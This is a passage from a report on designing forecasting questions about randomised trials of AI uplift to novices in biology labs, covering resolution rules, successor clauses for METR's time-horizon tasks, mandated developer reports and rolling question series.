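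For a question about the model's capability, the writer can require the opposite:

> Participants use a version that does not refuse requests, with all content filters switched off.

The Active Site trial would satisfy neither wording, because its models had no safety classifiers but still had their trained refusals. A writer who wants such a trial to count has to say so, perhaps by allowing "any version with fewer safeguards than the public product" in the capability question.

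Asking both questions provides the most information. If forecasters give a 40% chance that the unrestricted model passes the threshold and a 15% chance that the public product does, their forecasts imply at least a 25% chance that only the unrestricted model passes. But each question needs its own evidence, and developers usually remove safeguards for their trials, so the question about the public product is more likely to go unanswered.

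### When no study appears

| Choice | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| N/A | "If no qualifying study appears by 31 March 2028, the question resolves N/A." |
| Default "no" | "If no qualifying study appears by 31 March 2028, the question resolves 'no'." |
| Extension | "If a trial met the test date and its researchers have said they will publish, the publication date moves once, to 30 June 2028." |

On Metaculus, a question that depends on a missing study would normally resolve as "Ambiguous", which covers cases where the facts are unclear or an expected source has disappeared. "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but the question's assumptions failed. If a named source becomes defunct, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question's wording rules that out, so a writer who wants to rely on METR alone has to state this in the question.

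In its FAQ, Manifold reserves N/A resolutions for moderators and staff and tells creators not to make markets that rely on them, but the pandemic-agents and developer markets both had N/A rules. Under the guidance for Manifold moderators, reopening an unclear market or waiting a couple of months for its creator is preferable to cancelling it. If the creator doesn't respond and three moderators can't agree on an interpretation, the moderators resolve the market N/A.

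A creator can avoid this problem with a multiple-choice market whose answers are "ten points or more", "less than ten points" and "no qualifying study". Suppose the prices are 12%, 18% and 70%. The chance of a gain of ten points or more, given that a study appears, is then 12/(12 + 18), or 40%. Traders forecast both the finding and its publication, and the creator doesn't have to cancel the market if no study appears. Metaculus offers a similar tool, the conditional pair, in which forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't.

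Resolving a question as N/A can also bias the forecast. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests that cancellation should be equally likely whatever the true answer, and biology trials may break this rule because alarming results need a longer safety review. Suppose a trial has a 50% chance of finding large uplift, and the researchers have a 40% chance of publishing on time if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The break-even price is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, if the question resolves N/A when publication is late, and 20% if it defaults to "no". A longer waiting period would reduce both distortions.

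A public report can also leave out some of the evidence. For example, the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the main conclusions about risk but omits most of the key evidence behind them. An uplift question should therefore state whether a published conclusion is enough to resolve it or whether the public version must give both groups' results.

An extension needs a final date. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* has a deadline at the end of 2029, but one of several ways it can resolve "yes" is for someone to replicate a study from a less prestigious journal within two years. A study published in June 2029 would have until June 2031 to be replicated, and the rules don't cover this case. They also don't specify a model or its safeguards, and the market could resolve "yes" without any study if new regulations cite the risk.

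### When the source changes its method

The Manifold market on METR's doubling time has a successor clause that covers changes to METR's tasks, and METR's latest update is now a test of that clause.

The market offers ten possible ranges for the doubling time at the end of 2026. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of time horizon against release date for the record-setting models of the previous 12 months. The market's question is copied from a survey that, according to AI Futures Project, closed on 25 January. Unlike the survey's respondents, traders can react to later changes in METR's method.

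If METR updates its tasks, the market will use the new set, provided it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the old set nearly saturated, and since May METR's website has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that, according to Newsroom America, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

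Eli Lifland, the final judge under the rules, will have to decide whether the new set qualifies. He can easily call it a successor, since METR made it to measure the same thing, but comparable difficulty is harder to establish. Some of the new tasks are longer than any in the old set, so there is nothing of the same length to compare them with. The open-ended tasks are a bigger problem. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work, so an open-ended ten-hour task may be harder for AI than a tidy one.

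One way to check is to run the same models on both sets and compare their success at each length. Comparing them at only one length would not be enough, because Fithian found that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI changes as tasks get longer. The new set still seems the better basis for the market, at least for tasks that a computer can mark, since the old one can't reliably measure the models that will largely determine the slope for 2026.

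METR's estimate of 3.6 months would fall in the range from 3.5 to 4. But a figure 3% lower would fall in the range below, and some of the variations that ErnestScribbler tried moved the doubling time by several per cent.

Corrections can matter as much as a new test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Suppose horizons grow tenfold in a year, doubling every 3.6 months. If a correction lowers only the final horizon by 20%, the growth becomes eightfold and the doubling time, calculated from the two end points, rises to four months, which is the boundary of another range. A question writer can prevent arguments about later corrections by specifying the figures that METR displays at a stated time on 31 December.

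The market also lets Lifland include models released in 2026 but tested afterwards, if the late test gave them no unfair advantage. This is in effect a waiting period with no end date. Accepting results published by, say, 31 March 2027 would be clearer.

In early 2026 the formula gave 3.7 months. One trader pointed out that it would still work if METR stopped publishing, because it would use the models already measured. The market would then never need to resolve N/A for missing data, although its answer might cover only the first part of the year.

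A successor clause for other questions could read:

> If the source replaces its test, the question resolves using the new version, provided that at least three models have results on both versions and their scores differ by no more than 20% on average. Otherwise, the question resolves using the last result from the old version.

Without such a clause, someone has to choose an interpretation after people have placed their bets. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify criteria that events have made unworkable, but that is when traders have the most to gain from arguing over them.

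### Documents that arrive on a schedule

Some questions can avoid the uncertainty about publication by relying on documents that developers have to publish, or have promised to.

| Document | When it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report under SB 53 | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | For large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
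| Internal-use summary under SB 53 | Usually every three months | Risks from models used inside the company; confidential |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | All its public models, as of a date at most 30 days before publication |
| METR's time horizons | No fixed schedule | Models that METR has chosen to measure |

California counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A system card can serve as the transparency report, which must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require a trial with people, and developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The report is therefore a good source for resolving a question about whether a developer considers a model dangerous, but a poor one for measuring a ten-point gain.

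The law could also help with changes to a risk-rating scale, like OpenAI's in April 2025. A large developer that materially changes its risk framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A question about risk ratings could use that publication to trigger its successor clause.

Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports under a voluntary policy, which it revised five times between February and July 2026. A model released just after one report's cut-off date could go about seven months without a report, unless it is so much more capable that Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The policy also doesn't guarantee a controlled trial.

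### A complete question and three tests of it

The following question concerns the invented Model A and its public safeguards:

> Will a trial find that Model A raises novices' success at a laboratory biology task by at least ten percentage points? To qualify, a trial must randomly assign at least 75 people to Model A and the internet, and at least 75 to the internet alone, none with laboratory training beyond introductory university courses. The last participant must finish by 30 June 2027, and the researchers must publish the results by 31 March 2028. If a trial met the first deadline and its researchers have said they will publish, the publication deadline moves once, to 30 June 2028. The AI group must use the version of Model A released on 1 February 2027 and no other AI model, including later versions with the same name. Participants must use ordinary accounts with the public safeguards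 on. The researchers must define success before learning who was in which group. A redacted report qualifies if it gives both groups' success rates. The question resolves "yes" if the share of participants who complete the main task is at least ten percentage points higher in the AI group, "no" if a qualifying trial finds any other result, and N/A if no trial qualifies by the publication deadline. If several trials qualify, the result of the largest is used. Corrections count until the question resolves. Forecasts made after the first session of the trial used to resolve the question do not count.

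If the hypothetical trial from the start of the report had enough participants, it would resolve this question "yes", even though its results came out in November. The minimum group size makes a chance result less likely but doesn't rule it out. If AI made no difference and every participant had a 30% chance of success, a trial with 75 people in each group would still show a gain of ten percentage points or more about 9% of the time.

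Resolving the question still requires some judgement, for example about what counts as an introductory course. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council (a person or group named in the criteria) to make such decisions.

With the names and dates changed, the question can be run against three of the earlier studies:

| Study | Rules it would meet | Rules it would break | Answer |
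|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial, for Claude Opus 4 | Dates, group sizes, definition of success | Several models; filters off | N/A |
| Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 | Dates, a control group | Eight to ten people per group; safeguards off; graded plans, not a laboratory task | N/A |
| METR's second developer study, with the task changed to programming | Dates | Random assignment of tasks, not people; no single model | N/A |

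The question is clear enough to apply in all three cases, but it would not have produced a score in any of them. A comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes the general problem that more precise rules are more likely to drift from the question people wanted answered. Here people want to know whether AI helps novices, but the rules describe a trial that perhaps nobody will run.

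If looser rules accepted any mixture of public models, with or without filters, the Active Site trial would resolve the question "no", because its AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often than the controls. But that answer would no longer be specific to Claude Opus 4 or to the product with its filters on.

The question has no rule for participants who withhold work, so if it were loosened to accept the design of METR's developer study, it would also accept an estimate that METR itself called a bad proxy. The writer could add that a result does not qualify if its researchers call their main estimate unreliable. This would let researchers disqualify their own results, and they may be quicker to doubt a result that surprises them. The rule is probably still worth adding, because it would have given the developer market a clear N/A.

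A more practical fix is to write the question after a research team has announced the design of an upcoming trial. The writer can then match the rules on models, safeguards and group size to that trial, so forecasters only have to predict its result and whether it will be published on time.

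## Repeating trials and asking the question again

In August 2025, the last month of its laboratory trial, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the study. The institute could therefore write questions about that trial's results, and it asked 77 people to predict them before they were known. Because the questions were about this particular trial, it didn't matter that Active Site had added GPT-5 partway through.

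### Who predicted the trial best

The 77 people belonged to three groups: superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting), biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry and colleagues give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Number of people | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
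| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 12% without AI was not clearly wrong, since the controls' true success rate could have been as high as about 14%. With AI, four of 77 people succeeded, which fits a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% for this group was clearly too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% was a little too high. Most of the error was therefore in predicting the effect of AI, not the ability of novices.

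The virologists instead greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists were closer to the actual ratio, but the superforecasters were slightly closer on the gain in percentage points (8 against 10).

The groups were small, and no difference between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than three quarters of the samples.

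Three months later, 65 of the 77 people learned the results and answered again. One question was about the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. By the institute's own count, 26 forecasters lowered this estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although the institute wrote in its summary that most lowered it slightly. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

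### Forecasts that are waiting for a repeat

The institute also asked what the trial would find if somebody repeated it with newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. To score these forecasts, somebody has to run a trial with the same design, tasks and sample size, rather than rely on better benchmark scores or a different kind of trial.

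Even an exact repeat of the trial would test the forecasts only roughly. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, five successes (6.5%) is the only possible result in that range. If the true rate were exactly 7%, the trial would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. By the sample-size formula used earlier, researchers would need roughly 870 people with AI in each of the two years to reliably detect the predicted rise from 7% to 11%.

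A repeat could still show whether the forecasts were badly wrong, which would matter for estimates of risk. Respondents said that if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. They made their forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid some of the old models' mistakes, a finding that makes a larger gain more plausible.

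Active Site seems to have run or at least planned a suitable trial. MATS's *Active Site*, a page recruiting research fellows to work with the group, mentions "a new 2026 novice uplift study" that will provide chat logs, weekly notebook entries and results for each task. The weekly entries suggest a trial lasting several weeks. The page doesn't name the models or give the number of participants, and no results appear to be public yet.

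If Active Site changed the trial too much, that study can't be used to score the 7% forecast. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to "repeating and refining this methodology". These aims conflict because an easier task or a longer trial might measure uplift better but would not be the trial that people forecast. A faithful repeat would also have to use the 2025 trial's lowered threshold for producing the virus, or report results for both thresholds.

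### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, the trial organiser who wrote for METR, proposes running these trials about twice a year at first and more often later. Each would test several models. Developers would keep using benchmarks for models released between trials, and the trial results would show how far to trust those benchmarks.

The reason for combining them is that developers can no longer point to low benchmark scores as evidence that the risk is low, as they could when models scored below experts. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests.

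Learning how benchmark scores relate to uplift would take several trials. The 2025 trial provides one data point, in which models that beat virologists on written questions gave novices no clear advantage on the main outcome. A second trial with better models would provide another, but two points can't show whether uplift rises steadily with the score or stays near zero and then jumps. Active Site is considering other ways to fill the gaps. According to MATS, fellows might use past participants' records to build a simulated laboratory, or to predict how the same people would have done with a different model. Active Site would want to check such predictions against real results the fellows had not used.

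Twice-yearly trials would not keep the public evidence less than six months old. The 2025 trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication. If every trial took that long, the age of the newest public result, counted from its first session, would be:

| A trial starts every | First session to publication | Age of the newest result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 8 to 14 months |
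| 3 months | 8 months | 8 to 11 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 5 to 11 months |

Publishing three months sooner would therefore help more than running twice as many trials, and would probably cost much less.

Righetti compares the 2025 trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. Benchmarks have the advantage that anyone can rerun them on a new model. But if a benchmark's main value was to show that models fall short of experts, it may lose that value within months, which brings the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials closer together. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the money or that government AI institutes could run the trials.

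Finding staff would be harder. At the first trial's pace, two trials a year would need more than two teams of four. Even with the tasks already designed, somebody would have to search the transcripts for bad advice and teach novices to use new models.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. A company that keeps control of a model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds large uplift, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This doesn't work for a model that people can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. Righetti adds that the approach also fails if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Safeguards can take months to build, so a company that started on them only after a worrying result would lose much of the benefit of being able to reverse its decision.

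For a downloadable model, the useful evidence has to exist before release. A forecast could help with the decision to release the model, but a trial conducted afterwards could only show whether that decision had been a mistake.

### One trial that keeps recruiting

Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. It would recruit new participants as new models appeared. Medical researchers already run similar studies, called adaptive platform trials, in which several treatments share one set of procedures and one control group. Treatments can join or leave during the study under rules the researchers set in advance.

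Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, randomly assigned people in hospital with COVID-19 to usual care alone or to usual care plus a treatment. The researchers dropped hydroxychloroquine in June 2020 because it did not help. The same month, they found that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and hospitals made it part of usual care. The researchers added an antibody treatment to the trial in September.

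The researchers compared patients assigned to each treatment with patients assigned to usual care during the same period. Many of the antibody patients were also getting the steroid dexamethasone, which patients given usual care in March had not received. Comparing the antibody patients with the March patients would have attributed lives saved by the steroid to the antibodies.

Reusing an old control group would cause the same problem in a trial of AI. Suppose 7% of novices succeed with the internet alone in 2025 and 13% do in 2028, perhaps because websites have better instructions. If 20% succeed with a 2028 model, the uplift is seven percentage points. Comparing that 20% with the 2025 controls would give 13 points, and a question with a ten-point threshold would wrongly resolve "yes".

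Participants also change between trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who points out that even the same people might perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. This could widen the gap between the groups even if the models had not improved.

Using only current controls can hide gradual improvement, a problem the same practitioner compares to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. If free AI tools become part of ordinary internet use and researchers let the control group have them, both groups may improve. Success could rise from 5% to 40% in both groups over several years while the measured uplift stayed close to zero. Each report should therefore give both groups' success rates as well as the difference between them.

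Testing several models against a shared control group requires fewer participants. With 75 people in each group, three separate trials need 450 participants, while one trial with three AI groups and a single control group needs 300. But if the control group happens to do unusually badly, all three models will look better than they are. Three forecasting questions could then resolve "yes" because of the same chance result, and anyone who counted them as three separate findings would be misled.

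Laboratory work also makes continuous recruitment expensive. Suppose a trial added a new model every three months and compared 75 people using each model with 75 controls from the same period. It would have to recruit 600 people a year, about four times as many as Active Site recruited in 2025. At the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, it would cost about $7.5 million a year. The actual cost would probably be lower, since most of the 2025 costs were fixed.

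Each participant would also have to use the same model for the full eight weeks, even if its developer replaced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for this reason, but researchers can't always do that alone. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model refused more often after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. The interviewees suggested that developers guarantee a fixed version for as long as a study lasts.

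A trial with no natural end needs a rule about when to look at the results. If AI makes no difference and researchers test for an effect five times as data accumulate, using the usual 5% cut-off each time, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one. Medical trials use stricter cut-offs for early looks to limit this risk. A forecasting question about a continuous trial should specify which result counts, such as the first one published after 75 people in each group have finished.

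### Rolling questions and ladders of deadlines

A rolling question, in which the models change each round, suits repeated trials. People sometimes confuse it with a ladder of deadlines, a set of questions about whether the same event will have happened by each of several dates.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* is a ladder. It uses a question from Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, about whether an AI system exists that can "meaningfully improve" non-experts' ability to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or cause other severe harm. Working like a slightly better search engine is not enough. The market's creator planned to rely on developers' reports, or on independent ones if the developers' seemed untrustworthy. In June 2025 the prices were:

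| Deadline | Price | Implied chance that it first happens in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 57% | 57% at any time before the deadline |
| 1 January 2027 | 75% | 18% |
| 1 January 2028 | 83% | 8% |
| 1 January 2029 | 85% | 2% |
| 1 January 2030 | 87% | 2% |

The prices have to rise or stay level from one deadline to the next, because a system that exists by one deadline has also existed by any later one. Their differences show when traders expected the event. If no such system existed by the start of 2026, traders gave about a 42% chance of one appearing that year (18 of the remaining 43 percentage points). If none existed by the start of 2029, the chance for that year was only 13%. Traders may have thought a long delay would mean the task was harder than it looked. But very little play money was at stake, so the later prices may be unreliable.

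Once one deadline in a ladder resolves "yes", every later one does too, so the ladder can't show that uplift doubled the following year or that better safeguards removed it. A rolling question can resolve "yes" in one round and "no" in the next, so the probabilities for its rounds needn't rise over time. A forecaster could reasonably give 30% for 2027 and 20% for 2028 if developers were about to tighten their safeguards.

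Carlini's question and a rolling question also treat a late discovery differently. Suppose a study published in 2028 shows that a model released in 2026 gave novices substantial help. Carlini's wording covers systems that existed by 1 January 2027, including this model, so the question's creator would have to decide whether to change an answer already given. In a rolling question that assigns each trial to a round by its test date, the study can affect only one round.

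The institute's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 are close to a rolling question with two rounds, because the trial stays the same and the models change. But they include no rule for what happens if nobody runs the trial.

### A series of three rounds

The following series uses the 2025 trial's core tasks, so that the Active Site results can serve as a reference point:

> Round 1 covers trials whose last participant finishes in 2027, round 2 in 2028, and round 3 in 2029. In each round, will a trial find that AI raises novices' success at all three core tasks of the 2025 Active Site trial by at least ten percentage points? A trial must last eight weeks and randomly assign at least 75 novices to AI and the internet, and at least 75 to the internet alone. On the first day, the AI group must have the most capable model that each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers to the public, with safety classifiers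 off and trained refusals left in. These versions must stay available, unchanged, until the last session, and no other model may be added. Researchers must publish both groups' success rates by 30 September of the following year. A round resolves "yes" if the gain is at least ten points, "no" if a qualifying trial finds anything else, and N/A if no qualifying trial appears in time. If several qualify, the largest trial counts. Forecasts on a round close at the first session of the trial that resolves it.

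All three rounds can open on the same day. Forecasters can then show how they expect uplift to change, and revise their forecasts for the later rounds as results come in.

| Part of the series | From one round to the next |
|---|---|
| Tasks and definition of success | Fixed, using the lower virus threshold from 2025 |
| Participants' experience and minimum group sizes | Fixed |
| Length of the trial and waiting period | Fixed |
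| Ten-point threshold | Fixed |
| Types of safeguard switched on | Fixed, although each model's refusals will differ |
| AI models | Replaced by those current on the first day |
| People in both groups | Recruited again |
| The internet | Changes by itself; AI tools stay blocked for controls |

Researchers who want to improve a task can run the old and new versions side by side for one round. Without that comparison, they won't know whether a higher success rate came from better models or an easier task.

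The ten-point threshold makes false alarms rare. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial of the minimum size would have less than a 1% chance of showing a gain of at least ten points. The threshold would also miss some real effects. A trial of that size would reach it only about half the time if the true gain were exactly ten points, and about 80% of the time if the true gain were 15.

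The institute's respondents expected only 11% success with AI by 2030, so if they are right, all three rounds would probably resolve "no". Readers would learn little from three forecasts of 3% about how people expect uplift to develop. Asking forecasters for both groups' success rates too, as the institute did, would help because it would show a change from 7% to 12%, which is below the threshold.

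A round without a trial should resolve N/A. The organisers should not reuse the previous answer, lower the minimum group size to admit a weaker study, or combine new AI users with old controls. The next round goes ahead on schedule with the models current at that time. If a trial comes out after its deadline, the organisers can add its results to the public record under the year of testing, but the round stays N/A.

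Here is how the series might turn out, with invented results:

| Round | Internet only | With AI | Gain | Rolling answer | Answer on a ladder that defaults to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 14% | 6 points | No | No |
| 2028 | No trial | No trial | Unknown | N/A | No |
| 2029 | 18% | 30% | 12 points | Yes | Yes |

Success with AI rises by 16 points between the first and last rounds, but success in the control group rises by 10, so the uplift grows only from 6 points to 12. Comparing the 2029 AI group with the 2027 controls would give an uplift of 22 points. The ladder's "no" for 2028 could be mistaken for a finding, although nobody ran a trial that year.

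Empty rounds may be common. If each year had a 40% chance of a qualifying trial, independently of the others, there would be about a 22% chance that none of the three rounds had one and only a 35% chance that at least two did, which is the minimum for seeing any change. A companion question for each round, "Will a qualifying trial be published by the deadline?", would show how likely forecasters think an empty round is. It always resolves "yes" or "no", so its forecasters get a score even when nobody runs a trial.
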